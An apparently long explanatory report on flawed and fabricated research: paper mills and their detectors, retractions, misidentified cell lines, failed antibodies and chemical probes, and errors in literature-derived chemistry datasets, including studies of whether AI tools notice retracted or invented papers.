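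The most recent survey has over 700 variables. If none were related to depression and researchers tested all 700, about 35 would reach significance by chance. Suchak and colleagues found 28 papers that linked some factor to depression, none of which corrected for the tests in the others. After they corrected for 28 tests, 15 of the 28 associations were no longer significant. Even this correction may be too lenient, because it ignores any tests that researchers ran but did not publish.

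Researchers can also choose which years to analyse. Fourteen of the papers concerned one blood index of inflammation, and only four used all the years available. Two linked the index to diabetes, one using data from 2003–2018 and the other from 2017–2020, although the survey had suitable data from 1999 to 2020. Suchak and colleagues do not show that mills wrote these papers. A small group of researchers with good software could have produced many of them and believed the results.

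The same findings also appear repeatedly. Maupin, Suchak and colleagues (2025), in *Dramatic increases in redundant publications in the Generative AI era*, found 411 NHANES papers that studied the same factor and condition as at least one other. There were 12 such papers in 2022 and 198 in 2024, while the total number of NHANES papers only doubled. Six papers in one year linked the same score to chronic kidney disease. All six used the same survey, so they should not be counted as independent confirmations.

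In an example from Maupin and colleagues, three NHANES papers report that people with low vitamin D are more likely to be depressed, but a more thorough analysis found that the association disappeared after adjusting for diet quality and access to food. The three weaker papers had 30 citations between them, and the better one had 2. A literature-confined reasoner can download the survey data and run the adjusted analysis itself instead of relying on such counts. It could do the same for most of the 341 papers, which makes them much less dangerous to it than invented laboratory data.

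### Estimates of scale and growth

The Hindawi retractions are the largest set of cases a publisher has investigated. The company retracted over 8,000 articles in 2023, more than all publishers together in any earlier year, according to Retraction Watch's *Hindawi reveals process for retracting more than 8,000 paper mill articles* (2023). Scancar and colleagues put the two-year total at nearly 11,000. These totals cover only the papers one publisher acted on, so they are weak evidence about publishers that looked less hard. Some of the retracted papers may also be genuine studies that happened to appear in a corrupted special issue.

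Richardson and colleagues tried to measure the growth of paper mills by combining experts' lists of suspected mill papers, 32,786 in all. The yearly number of these papers had doubled every 1.5 years, compared with every 3.3 years for retractions and every 15 years for all scientific publications. The 1.5-year figure is uncertain because the lists also grow when more people search for mill papers. Richardson and colleagues accept that large-scale fraud may always have existed and only recently come to light. However, most experts think that the great majority of mill papers remain undetected.

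Scancar and colleagues avoided part of this problem by applying one detector to every year. They fine-tuned BERT, a language model, to distinguish retracted mill papers in cancer research from presumably genuine ones by their titles and abstracts. It identified 87% of the mill papers not used in training, and wrongly flagged 4% of the genuine papers in one test and 1% in another. It flagged 261,245 of 2.6 million cancer papers from 1999 to 2024, or 9.87%. The flagged share of each year's papers rose from about 1% in the early 2000s to over 15% in the early 2020s.

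At the error rates found in testing, the true share of mill papers would be about 7% if the false alarm rate was 4%, or about 10% if it was 1%. But the presumably genuine papers used in testing came mostly from four elite journals, Nordic institutions and highly cited Taiwanese work. If the detector wrongly flagged 10% of ordinary honest papers, false alarms alone could account for the 9.87% of papers it flagged. It flagged a low share of papers from the early 2000s, which is evidence against such a high false alarm rate. That evidence is not conclusive, because few honest researchers then wrote about topics that mills later favoured, such as microRNAs.

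The detector flagged 36% of papers from Chinese institutions, so it matters whether it responds to a Chinese style of writing. The fact that 90% of the mill papers it missed had Chinese first authors is weak evidence against such a bias, though Scancar and colleagues find some reassurance in it because a biased detector should seldom miss those papers. Chinese papers made up 47% of the test sets, and few of the genuine papers, which made up half of each set, were likely to be Chinese. About nine in ten of the mill papers must therefore have been Chinese too, so the detector missed them at about the same rate as the others. The false alarm rate for ordinary Chinese papers would be more useful, but Scancar and colleagues did not measure it, and the only genuine mainland Chinese papers used for training came from the four elite journals.

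Surveys estimate the share of researchers who admit to misconduct, not the share of papers that are fabricated. Richardson and colleagues cite a 2002 survey of US scientists with government funding, in which 0.2% of mid-career and 0.5% of early-career researchers admitted to falsifying data in the previous three years. In a 2022–2023 survey of medical residents in southwest China, 46.7% said they had bought or sold papers, let others write papers for them, or written papers for others. People tend to under-report misconduct, so 0.2% is probably too low. The 46.7% is hard to interpret because it includes ghost-writing, which can involve real data.

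### Detection signals and how mills adapt

Paper mills once had to get copied text past plagiarism software, and some used programs that replace words with synonyms. These programs produced what integrity researchers call "tortured phrases", such as "counterfeit consciousness" for "artificial intelligence". Richardson and colleagues searched for such phrases in conference papers published by the engineering body IEEE, and found 183 conferences with more papers containing them than chance would explain. At least seven conference series had this excess at every meeting for three or more years, which suggests that the organisers contributed to the problem.

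Wrong nucleotide sequences are another sign of fabrication. Molecular biology papers list the sequences of the short pieces of DNA or RNA used in the experiments, and readers can look up which gene each one matches. Honest scientists also make mistakes here, so an error does not prove fraud. But Scancar and colleagues' detector flagged 72% of 873 papers that others had criticised for wrong sequences or misidentified cells, using only their titles and abstracts, so two unrelated methods often pick out the same papers.

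Behaviour around a paper can also be a warning sign. According to deevybee, investigators of Hindawi's special issues noticed irrelevant references and authors whose email addresses belonged to other institutions. Nick Wise, a Cambridge researcher whose work led to hundreds of retractions, argued in Times Higher Education's *Beware ballooning publication rates, says research fraudbuster* (2022) that publishers should worry when a journal's output rises tenfold. Very fast acceptance is a less useful signal. Richardson and colleagues found 88 *PLOS ONE* editors with unusually many quick decisions, but few authors disproportionately linked to them, and the journal had once encouraged editors to be quick.

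Language models make fabricated papers harder to detect from their wording. Maupin and colleagues asked versions of ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Pro to rewrite published NHANES papers so that plagiarism software would not recognise them, and changed the numbers to fit a slightly different group of participants. Each paper took about two hours. A leading plagiarism checker found overall similarity of 26%, 19% and 14% in the three papers. No single source exceeded 5%, the level at which editors would normally look closer, and the papers contained no tortured phrases. The test was small, but the result is unsurprising because the software compares wording, which the models had changed.

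The BERT detector will probably age in the same way, because it learned from templates that mills used mostly between 2013 and 2023. The number of papers it flagged each year peaked in 2022 and then fell slightly. Scancar and colleagues suggest that publishers may have had some success, that PubMed may not yet have listed all the recent papers, or that mills may have switched to new templates. Three journals are testing the detector without telling authors when it flags a paper, so that mills cannot learn what to avoid.

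### After publication

Retraction is slow and incomplete. Richardson and colleagues assembled 2,213 articles that shared images with other articles, so the studies could not have taken place as described. By March 2024, journals had retracted 34.1% of them. About 91% of the articles dated from 2020 or earlier, so more than half of the set had gone unretracted for over three years. Wiley found the paper mill problem at Hindawi in September 2022, about 20 months after it bought the company. The critic jamesclaims points out in *The Hindawi Files. Part 2* that public reports had by then already shown clear signs of mill activity there.

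If the growth rates that Richardson and colleagues found continue, the backlog will get worse, because suspected mill papers will more than quadruple in the 3.3 years that retractions take to double.

Other papers cite the false ones in the meantime. Medical Brief quotes Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist at the University of Toulouse, as saying that other papers had cited Hindawi's retracted articles more than 35,000 times. That is only three or four citations per article, and some will have come from other mill papers, since mills often cite their own papers. The total also doesn't show how many of the citations came after retraction. Even after an article is retracted, readers may still find an archived copy or a Wikipedia page that relies on it.

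A false trial does more damage when a systematic review includes it, because doctors may follow the pooled result. If two honest trials find no effect and a false one of the same size finds an effect of 0.6, the average is 0.2. Reviews with so few trials are common, and the median Cochrane meta-analysis combines only three effect sizes. Carlisle judged 17% of the trials submitted to *Anaesthesia* after March 2019 to be bad enough to retract. If 17% of published trials were that bad, a review of three would have about a 43% chance of including at least one. The real chance is probably lower because journals reject some of these trials, though rejected trials can be submitted elsewhere.

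### Whether AI systems notice retracted or invented research

Language models that learn from the literature also learn from its retracted papers. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) gave three models without internet access the titles and abstracts of 161 retracted papers that had attracted unusual public attention. OpenAI's GPT OSS 120B, Google's Gemma 3 27B and DeepSeek R1 70B answered that 82%, 84% and 88% of the papers, respectively, had not been retracted. When the models did recognise a retraction, their explanation was often wrong.

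Thelwall also tested the models on 34,070 other articles, and they wrongly classified an article as retracted in about 0.1% of their usable answers. But when he asked whether articles contained clear errors in their methods, Gemma's answer was yes for at least 97% of the articles in every journal, and the lowest rate in his results was 58%. Thelwall checked 30 articles by hand and found plausible errors in only two, so this question could not have separated bad papers from ordinary ones.

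Internet access helps AI tools recognise retracted papers, but not reliably. Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, tested nine free tools on 15 retracted papers between June and September 2025. For each paper, they asked for an overview of the topic, relevant articles and a summary of the paper, and asked whether it had been retracted and why. ChatGPT 5 answered all five questions correctly for eight papers, Claude 3.5 for seven and Gemini 2.5 for six. SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus, all marketed for research, did so for none. The scoring was strict, and calling a retracted paper "controversial" counted as wrong. Even so, every tool included at least two of the 15 papers in its topic overviews without a warning.

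An AI tool that is better at finding papers can also be more likely to use unreliable ones. In *AI misuse of retracted literature*, researchers asked chatbots 93 questions about the content of retracted stem cell papers. ChatGPT-4o relied on retracted papers for 74 of its answers, Grok 3 for 53 and DeepSeek for one. ChatGPT was also the best at identifying which article a question came from, so DeepSeek's low number may reflect poor searching rather than an ability to avoid retracted papers.

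All three studies used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. Checking for retractions is also easy to automate. Before a model uses a paper, a program can look it up in Retraction Watch's public database, which held over 64,000 records in June 2025. But this removes only papers that a journal has retracted, which would be about a third of the papers with shared images in Richardson and colleagues' set.

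Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a researcher at the University of Gothenburg, tested what happens with an invented claim by making up an eye condition, bixonimania, supposedly linked to blue light from screens. In early 2024 her team described it in two blog posts and two preprints. She told Scientific American, in *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, that the lead author's name translates as "the Lying Loser", that the paper thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise and that its methods section admitted the study was made up.

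Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* reports that by April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot was calling bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition" and Google's Gemini was explaining its cause. ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms matched it. A peer-reviewed paper then cited one of the preprints as evidence of an emerging condition. Osmanovic Thunström thinks this citation made the chatbots more likely to treat the disease as real. Neither magazine reports a test of newer models. The experiment shows that chatbots will repeat a claim that few sources mention and none confirms. It doesn't show whether a model that read the whole preprint would have treated the disease as real. A serious imitation of a real paper would be a much harder test.

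### Discounting suspect papers as a group

A reader could ignore every paper that a detector flags. The table applies this rule to 1,000 papers, using a detector that catches 87% of mill papers, the rate for Scancar and colleagues' detector. The false alarm rates of 1% and 4% come from their tests, and 20% is an assumption about how badly the detector might do on honest papers that resemble mill papers.

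| Share from mills | False alarm rate | Mill papers dropped | Sound papers dropped | Mill share of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 87 of 100 | 9 of 900 | 1.4% |
| 10% | 4% | 87 of 100 | 36 of 900 | 1.5% |
| 3% | 4% | 26 of 30 | 39 of 970 | 0.4% |
| 10% | 20% | 87 of 100 | 180 of 900 | 1.8% |

At the tested error rates, the rule removes most of the mill papers and at most 4% of the sound ones. That would suit someone surveying a whole field. But if 3% of papers came from mills, 39 of the 65 papers dropped would be sound. The losses are also uneven. If the rule wrongly flagged 20% of honest Chinese papers, about 43% of the Chinese papers it flagged would be sound, and a reader who dropped them would lose much of the genuine work on gastric and liver cancer, which are common in China.

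Ignoring a whole subfield is much cruder. Richardson and colleagues found that the yearly retraction rate peaked at about 4% for papers on microRNAs and cancer, compared with about 0.1% for papers on the gene-editing tool CRISPR-Cas9. Correction rates were similar in both subfields, so more careful reading in one is unlikely to explain the difference. The higher retraction rate is a good reason to start with more doubt about a microRNA paper. But even if mills had written 20% of the papers on microRNAs and cancer, ignoring the whole subfield would discard four genuine papers for each one from a mill.

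Giving a suspect paper less weight is usually better than dropping it. With a 4% false alarm rate, a flag multiplies the odds that a paper came from a mill by about 20, raising a 10% probability to about 70%. At that probability, a flagged paper counts for little as the only support for a claim. If unflagged papers from unconnected groups report the same result with their own data, the reader can rely on those and lose almost nothing by ignoring the flagged one.

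## Misidentified cells and faulty reagents as errors the text does not show

Papers based on mislabelled cells or faulty reagents pass the checks that expose fabrication, because the experiments were real. A reader can usually detect the error only if someone else has tested the same material and published the result.

### How a cell line comes to have the wrong name

A cell line is a population of cells, often from a tumour, that divides indefinitely in the laboratory. The first human line, HeLa, came from Henrietta Lacks's cervical cancer in 1951. At first, laboratories passed cells to one another informally, often in thermos flasks wrapped in newspaper, according to the 2026 review *Genetic Insights into the Economic Toll of Cell Line Misidentification*.

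HeLa cells grow fast, and a shared pipette or bottle can carry a few of them into another flask. Suppose one cell in a million is HeLa, and HeLa cells double every day while the others take two days. After 40 days the two populations are about equal, and ten days later HeLa makes up 97% of the cells in a flask that still has its original label. The risk is greatest when someone is starting a new line, because a contaminant that is already immortal can replace the patient's cells before anybody has studied them. Every laboratory that is then sent the "new" line gets the contaminant instead.

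Short tandem repeat (STR) profiling can reveal the switch. At certain places in the genome, a short DNA sequence repeats several times in a row, and the number of repeats varies between people. Most people have two different numbers at each place, one from each parent. A laboratory counts the repeats at eight or more places and compares the counts with those from a donor sample or a database. Cells lose some of these repeat sequences in culture, so analysts accept a close match.

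Misidentified cells can even make a finding look better supported. To rule out that an effect was peculiar to ALVA-31, a prostate cancer line, one study also tested PC-3, supposedly a different prostate line. *The ghosts of HeLa* (Horbach and Halffman, 2017) points out that ALVA-31 is PC-3, so both tests used the same line.

### How many papers used the wrong cells

The International Cell Line Authentication Committee (ICLAC), a group of volunteer scientists, keeps the *Register of Misidentified Cell Lines* (2026), which has 608 entries. Of these, 560 have no known authentic stock. HeLa, the most common contaminant, accounts for 145 entries, and 73 lines come from a different species than claimed.

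Horbach and Halffman searched for papers based on 451 lines from an earlier version of the register, all without known authentic stock. They found 32,755 papers, with over 500,000 citations. Up to 10% may be false positives, such as papers that gave the cells' true origin. But the search probably missed many more, because it relied on citations to the papers that first described the lines and on line names in titles, abstracts and keywords, where researchers rarely put them, according to Souren, Fusenig and colleagues (2022) in *Cell line authentication*. The 32,755 papers are under 0.8% of the literature on cells, but that literature includes many papers on work that used no cell line. Not all 32,755 papers are wrong, since some experiments work with almost any human cell.

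Tests of the cells themselves give a better idea of how common misidentification is. Souren and colleagues report on manuscripts submitted to the *International Journal of Cancer*, which requires proof of identity for every human cell line before peer review, and summarise tests by national cell collections in Germany and China.

| Cells | Number tested | Wrong identity |
|---|---|---|
| Lines in manuscripts considered by the journal, 2018–2021 | 4,138 | 5.2% |
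| Leukaemia and lymphoma lines from their originators or a cell bank, 1990–2014 | 848, with the next row | 15%, falling to 6% |
| Leukaemia and lymphoma lines from other laboratories, 1990–2014 | 848, with the previous row | 14–18% |
| Lines sent to the Chinese collection, reported in 2015 | 380 | 25% |
| Samples of lines first established in China, from the same report | 69 | 86% |

The 5.2% misidentification rate is probably too low for the wider literature. Researchers who know a journal will check their cells may submit work with fewer misidentified lines, and those who submitted never supplied valid documents for a quarter of the lines. The rate was higher for some cancers, at 16% for liver lines and 25.4% for gastric lines.

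Some papers name cell lines that match no known line. Oste, Pathmendra and colleagues (2024), in *Misspellings or "miscellings"*, checked the materials in 36 recent papers on miR-145, a small RNA molecule. They found misidentified cell lines in 17% of the papers and wrong nucleotide sequences in 56%. In these and other papers, they also found 23 names that did not correspond to any indexed human line. Researchers said they had obtained six of these lines from repositories with public catalogues, but Oste and colleagues could not find them there. According to a news report, *Hundreds of cancer papers mention cell lines that don't seem to exist*, the team traced eight misspelled names through 420 papers from 2004 to 2023. In 235 of these, the details suggested that the experiments had never taken place, and miscopied names may account for some of the rest.

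### The literature on MDA-MB-435

In January 1976, researchers at the MD Anderson Hospital in Texas began culturing cells from a woman with metastatic breast cancer, and named the line MDA-MB-435. It grew fast and spread in mice, so many laboratories used it to study how breast cancer spreads. In 1992 it became part of the NCI-60, a panel of lines for testing cancer drugs.

In 2000, researchers measured gene activity across the panel and found that MDA-MB-435 resembled melanoma, a skin cancer. Genetic tests later showed that it shared a donor with M14, a melanoma line from a man in Los Angeles, so at least one of the labels was wrong. Some researchers still thought the line came from breast cancer, because the cells could make proteins typical of breast tissue. A 2009 letter noted that MDA-MB-435 cells had two X chromosomes and suggested that M14 might be the mislabelled line, which was a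 reasonable inference but wrong.

In *Authentication of M14 melanoma cell line proves misidentification of MDA‐MB‐435*, Korch, Hall and colleagues (2017) settled the question by testing M14 cells frozen in December 1975, seven weeks before anyone cultured MDA-MB-435, and serum taken from the melanoma patient in 1973. The serum yielded 30 values at 16 genetic markers, and a descendant of MDA-MB-435 yielded 24, of which 23 matched the serum. This is an 85% match (twice the shared number divided by the total, or 46 out of 54). The M14 cells from 1975 matched at 93%. The cells had probably lost most of the man's Y chromosome and duplicated his X, which would explain why they looked female.

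Korch and colleagues worked out from published papers that M14 had been in culture at least six months before MDA-MB-435. But somebody could still have mixed up M14 with another cell line after that, and only the frozen samples could rule that out.

Many researchers ignored the evidence even when it was strong. Korch and colleagues found 221 papers from 2013–2016 that named MDA-MB-435 in the title or abstract, and 123 of them (56%) still described it as a breast cancer line. *Density-dependent lineage instability of MDA-MB-435 breast cancer cells* (2013) acknowledges "fierce debate" about the line but treats it as breast cancer. The 2009 letter had been cited 159 times by July 2017. After Korch and colleagues published their results, the line still appeared in six manuscripts that the *International Journal of Cancer* considered between 2018 and 2021.

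A reader who knows the true identity of a misidentified cell line can still use some of the work done with it. If a drug kills MDA-MB-435 cells, that is evidence about melanoma. But if researchers compared MDA-MB-435 with a less aggressive breast line to learn what makes breast cancer spread, they were comparing two different cancers, and correcting the label does not make their conclusion valid.

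### Antibodies tested against knockout cells

Biologists use antibodies, proteins that bind to a particular target, to find one protein among thousands. In a western blot, the antibody marks its target as a dark band. In immunoprecipitation it pulls the target out of a mixture, and in immunofluorescence it makes the target glow inside the cell. If the antibody binds a different protein, the researcher still sees a band or a glow.

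A good test of an antibody uses two versions of the same cells, one of them a "knockout" that lacks the gene for the antibody's target. The signal should disappear in the knockout cells. The YCharOS project, based at McGill University in Montreal, tests commercial antibodies this way and publishes all the results. *Scaling of an antibody validation procedure enables quantification of antibody performance* (Ayoubi, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) gives results for the project's first 614 antibodies, sold for detecting 65 human proteins. The table gives the share that worked for each type of antibody. Polyclonal antibodies are mixtures from an animal's blood, monoclonal ones come from a single clone of cells, and recombinant ones come from a known DNA sequence. The last column shows how often published papers relied on an antibody that failed.

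| Use | Polyclonal | Monoclonal | Recombinant | Papers using an antibody that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western blot | 27% | 41% | 67% | 31% of 2,010 |
| Immunoprecipitation | 39% | 32% | 54% | 35% of 105 |
| Immunofluorescence | 22% | 31% | 48% | 22% of 548 |

Manufacturers' recommendations were unreliable, as only 39% of the 293 antibodies recommended for immunofluorescence worked. Researchers seem to have chosen better antibodies than the average one on sale, since more than half of every type failed in immunofluorescence but only 22% of papers relied on one that failed. Wide use is therefore some evidence that an antibody works, though the project had earlier found that a widely used antibody for a protein involved in motor neurone disease did not.

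These failures do not prove that the images in the papers are wrong. Ayoubi and colleagues used one standard protocol for each use, but researchers often adjust theirs to suit a protein, and an antibody that fails under one protocol may work under another. A control in the paper itself would be good evidence for a particular image, but of 112 papers that used a failed antibody for immunofluorescence, 88% contained no validation data. Companies chose which antibodies to submit and may have held back weak ones. An older and less rigorous survey, cited in *Improving the integrity and reproducibility of research that uses antibodies* (2024), found more than half of some 20,000 commercial antibodies unsuitable for staining tissue.

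### Chemical probes at the wrong dose or without controls

A chemical probe is a small molecule that researchers use to block one protein and see what changes. It must be potent and selective, but even the most selective probe affects other proteins at a high enough dose. Specialists therefore recommend staying within a maximum concentration, repeating the experiment with a nearly identical compound that does not block the target, and confirming the result with a second probe that has a different structure.

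*Systematic literature review reveals suboptimal use of chemical probes* (Sterling, Baker and colleagues, 2023) examined 662 papers that used one of eight well-regarded probes on cells. In 22% of the papers, researchers exceeded the recommended concentration throughout, with 2% doing so for the probe THZ1 and 70% for UNC0638. An inactive control compound was available for 420 of the papers, but researchers left it out of 92% of them. A second probe existed for 509 papers, and in 58% of those researchers relied on one. All three precautions were possible in 267 papers, and researchers took all three in 11 of them (4%).

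A reader can detect these faults because researchers normally report doses and controls. The Chemical Probes Portal, a website where experts rate probes and recommend doses, covered 803 probes by 2024 (*The Chemical Probes Portal*). A program could check every paper against those recommendations.

The reader learns that a conclusion lacks support, but it may still be true. Some researchers may have had a good reason for using a high dose. The inactive compound is also an imperfect control, because changing a single atom can remove activity against 80% of a probe's targets. If the compound has no effect, that may be only because it no longer hits the unintended protein that caused the result.

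Good practice doesn't make results reliable if a probe is less selective than experts believe. In 81% of the 153 papers on the inhibitor GSK-J4, researchers kept within one of the recommended doses, and the Portal gives the probe three stars out of four. But Heinemann and co-workers had challenged its selectivity in 2014.

### What other papers can correct

Checking cell line names against the register is the simplest correction. Human readers seldom do it, but a program could do it for every cell line in every paper. Horbach and Halffman looked at 18 papers on JCA-1, a supposed prostate line, that were published after another team had shown that it came from a bladder cancer. Only three showed any awareness of the problem.

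Checking cell lines against the register of misidentified lines would catch somewhat more than half of the errors. Of the 216 misidentified lines that Souren and colleagues found in manuscripts, 126 (58%) were on record as false with no authentic stock. With those 126 removed, about 2.2% of the remaining lines would still be misidentified, and probably more, because unlisted errors can't be found in lines that came without documents. The register grows slowly because the committee waits for strong evidence. ICLAC's *Register of Misidentified Cell Lines Version 14 Release Notes* (2026) record 15 additions to the main list in nearly two years.

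Misspelled names can also hide contaminated cell lines. Retraction Watch's *Misspelled cell lines take on new lives* describes what appeared to be five such misspellings, which an exact search would miss. A looser search finds them but also raises false alarms. For example, it could flag MDA-MB-436, a genuine breast cancer line whose name differs by one digit from that of the melanoma line.

Genetic data published for other purposes can expose errors that are not yet on any list. A survey of gene activity across a panel of cell lines gave the first sign of a problem with MDA-MB-435, and anyone with those data could have repeated the comparison. M14 has a BRAF mutation that occurs in 50–70% of melanomas and is rare in breast cancer, so finding it in a supposed breast line should raise suspicion. One mutation is weak evidence because cultured cells change over time, but a match at many places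 in the genome is strong evidence.

Souren and colleagues discovered without a new experiment that SPC-A1, a supposed lung cancer line, was a liver cancer line. Its STR profile had matched nothing in the available databases, but two years later they searched an updated database and found a match. Many such comparisons are still impossible. Cellosaurus (2026), the largest catalogue of cell lines, has STR profiles for only 10,073 of its 168,970 lines, about 6%.

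A reader can look up an antibody's catalogue number in the YCharOS reports. The first 614 antibodies covered are about one in 2,600 of the 1.6 million on sale, although the reports include some of the most used products and the project continues. Its 2026 reports concentrate on antibodies that manufacturers can renew indefinitely, and one of these reports, *A guide to selecting high-performing antibodies for Netrin-1*, acknowledges that some of the most cited polyclonal antibodies may be missing. Coverage is therefore weakest for older papers, which often used polyclonals.

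### When nobody tested the batch

A published test of a cell line applies only to the sample tested, and a paper may rest on a different sample. The register lists 48 lines for which both false and authentic stocks exist, so the name of such a line does not tell a reader which stock a laboratory used. A line with no recorded problems can also become contaminated in a single laboratory, and no paper will mention it unless somebody there ran a DNA test.

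The source of the cells gives some indication of the risk. In the German collection's tests, about one in six lines from other laboratories was misidentified, compared with 6% of recent samples from originators or cell banks. If a team gets the same result in three second-hand lines, each with a one-in-six chance of being misidentified, there is a 42% chance that at least one is misidentified but only about a 0.5% chance that all three are. The result is therefore fairly safe if the errors are independent, but less so if HeLa cells contaminated every culture in the laboratory or if two of the names refer to the same cells. Souren and colleagues describe a manuscript based entirely on three brain tumour lines, one of which was derived from another.

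Polyclonal antibodies vary from batch to batch. Once a batch has sold out, nobody can test it, and testing a later batch with the same catalogue number gives only indirect evidence about the earlier one.

Even a statement that the researchers authenticated their cells does not prove that the cells were correctly identified. Souren and colleagues received six manuscripts with clearly falsified documents, such as invoices for lines that the named supplier does not sell. They also found cell banks and companies in China that were distributing HeLa cells under other names, sometimes with misleading authentication reports, so a researcher could have reported the wrong identity in good faith.

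### What identifiers and authentication rules have changed

Many journals now ask for a Research Resource Identifier (RRID), a unique code for each cell line, antibody or other resource. The code removes confusion over spelling, and a researcher who looks up the code for a false line sees a warning. Souren and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Babic et al. that found fewer problematic lines in papers that used RRIDs. The codes may have prevented some errors, but careful researchers are also more likely to use them.

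Journals differ in whether they require DNA evidence of a cell line's identity. In 2017, *The need for a worldwide consensus for cell line authentication* reported that the roughly 150 *Nature* journals required authentication, while the more than 200 BioMed Central journals only encouraged it. The *International Journal of Cancer* has required it since 2010 and, according to Souren and colleagues, checks the documents more strictly than other journals do. Even so, about 65% of its submissions from 2018 to 2021 arrived without valid documents.

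Strict screening at one journal can keep false cell lines out of its own papers, but not out of the wider literature. Souren and colleagues followed 63 manuscripts that one such journal had rejected for serious cell line problems, after it told the researchers why. Other journals published 50 of them, and 45 of those still included data from the false lines. In five cases, the researchers had renamed a known false line, so a check against the register would miss it.

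Surveys of cell lines show limited progress. Among leukaemia and lymphoma lines, the error rate fell from 15% to 6% between 1990 and 2014 for lines from originators and cell banks, but not for lines passed between laboratories. The Chinese collection reported a rate of 24.1% for 2019, compared with 25% in its 2015 report. For samples from hospitals, it reported about 45%.

Antibody makers have responded more quickly. The YCharOS results conflicted with the manufacturers' recommendations for 409 of the 614 antibodies. The companies withdrew 73 of these from sale and changed the recommended uses of 153. These changes help future buyers, and a withdrawal also gives readers a reason to doubt earlier papers that relied on the product.

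Journals have done little about the papers already published. Horbach and Halffman propose attaching a notice to each affected paper giving the true identity of the cells, and Souren and colleagues support linking cell line databases to publications. For lines already on the register, a reasoner with access to every paper could make those links itself.

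## Literature data in chemistry and materials science as training data

Chemists and materials scientists often train models on measurements or recipes taken from thousands of papers. A mistake that a careful reader of one paper might notice is easier to miss among thousands of entries.

### How a paper becomes an entry in a dataset

Some collections depend on people who read papers and type in what they find. ChEMBL, a public database, covers more than 2.4 million compounds and records how strongly they act on proteins and other targets. Reaxys, a commercial database, records chemical reactions from journals and patents. Collections of metal-organic frameworks (MOFs), porous crystals built from metal atoms and organic linkers, start from the crystal structures that chemists deposit with their papers. Software then prepares the files for simulations. NIST, the US standards agency, describes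 turning tables, plots and text into structured data as very labour-intensive, and uses software for the repetitive parts.

Language models can now do much of the reading. *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* (Manoj, Aiyer and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that collects published measurements of how strongly an electric field changes the way a crystal bends light. It cost less than ten US cents per paper. In its latest run, the system extracted 816 candidate values from 43 papers, and automatic checks stopped 402 of them. Even so, 30 of the 112 values it accepted from three benchmark papers (27%) were defective. Many errors in the project came from assigning a number to the wrong quantity. The system once recorded an electric field of 5 kV/cm as a temperature of 5 K, and the label of a crystal direction, 110, as a coefficient.

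Other extraction errors look normal. In an example from *RxnMiner* (2026), Claude Opus 5 misread a table of reactions and left a chlorine atom out of both the starting material and the product. The error spread to all three entries in the table, and a check that the structures were well formed would not have caught it. Careful auditing can reduce the error rate. A late audit of *ORCHID* (2026), a collection of thermodynamic measurements on materials, found errors in 4 of 80 sampled records, though AI tools assisted the audit and may have missed some.

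Better extraction cannot fix a paper that contradicts itself. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Literature Data Mislead Artificial Intelligence in Materials Discovery*, examined 83 papers on gel electrolytes, battery materials that conduct ions. In nine of them, the conductivity in the text did not match the one in the graph. Some graphs did not make clear which quantity was on the vertical axis. In one, three plausible readings of the same point gave conductivities of 7.2 × 10⁻⁴, 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ and 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ siemens per centimetre, a 300-fold range, and all three values were believable for such a material. In another case, a database used for machine learning recorded a value in siemens per metre as siemens per centimetre, making it 100 times too large.

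A correct number can also be recorded without the conditions that give it meaning. Water boils at 100 °C at sea level but at about 90 °C at an altitude of 3,000 metres, so a boiling point has to be given with its pressure. Willighagen (2023), in *Boiling points in Wikidata*, describes copying values from a handbook into the public database Wikidata without the pressures, because entering them slowed him down and he could add them later by script. Often the conditions were never properly recorded, so they can't be added later. *Statistical Curation of Thermophysical Data* reports that ILThermo, a database on ionic liquids, often holds conflicting measurements of the same system at the same temperature and pressure. It attributes many of the conflicts to differences in instruments, methods or sample handling that nobody documented properly. Manoj and colleagues found the same problem in their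 own data, and think that missing conditions become the main limit once wrong numbers are under control.

Errors do the most damage when someone searches a dataset for the best material, because a misplaced decimal point can produce an exceptional value. In a simulated dataset with known true values, Manoj and colleagues found that 89% of the 20 largest values were errors. Their checks caught 81% of all errors, and 85% of the values they flagged were wrong. A model trained on the cleaned data came within about 3% of the accuracy of one trained on error-free data.

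### What published reactions leave out

Chemists seldom publish failed reactions, a form of publication bias that makes it hard to learn from papers which conditions work best. Suppose solvent A worked in 900 of 1,500 attempts and solvent B in 100 of 105. B works 95% of the time and A only 60%, but the published successes favour A by nine to one, so a model trained on them will recommend A.

The Suzuki coupling joins two carbon fragments and is a standard tool for making drugs. In *Machine Learning May Sometimes Simply Capture Literature Popularity Trends* (2022), Beker, Roszak and colleagues assembled more than 10,000 published examples of the reaction involving heterocycles, rings that contain atoms such as nitrogen. They trained models to predict the best conditions for a given pair of fragments. Even when choosing only the solvent and the base, no model did significantly better than recommending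 whatever chemists had used most often. Changing the type of model or the way of describing the molecules made no difference. Beker and colleagues suggest that the data reflected chemists' personal preferences, the availability of solvents and reagents, and a lack of negative results.

Some of the same chemists then turned to experiments. In *Closed-loop optimization of general reaction conditions for heteroaryl Suzuki–Miyaura coupling*, Angello and colleagues (2022) used a robot to run reactions that a model chose, and fed every result back to the model. The conditions they found gave twice the average yield of a widely used standard recipe. The reaction was therefore predictable enough to improve, but the improvement came from experiments that were not in the literature.

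*Prediction of chemical reaction yields using deep learning* (Schwaller et al., 2021) reports a model that explained about 95% of the variation in yields (R² of 0.95) across several thousand reactions run by a single robotic system, but only 10 to 20% of the variation in yields taken from US patents. The robotic test was easier because its reactions recombined ingredients the model had already seen. But patent yields also depend on the scale of the reaction, the chemist's skill and how much product was lost in purification, and patents seldom give enough detail to separate these effects.

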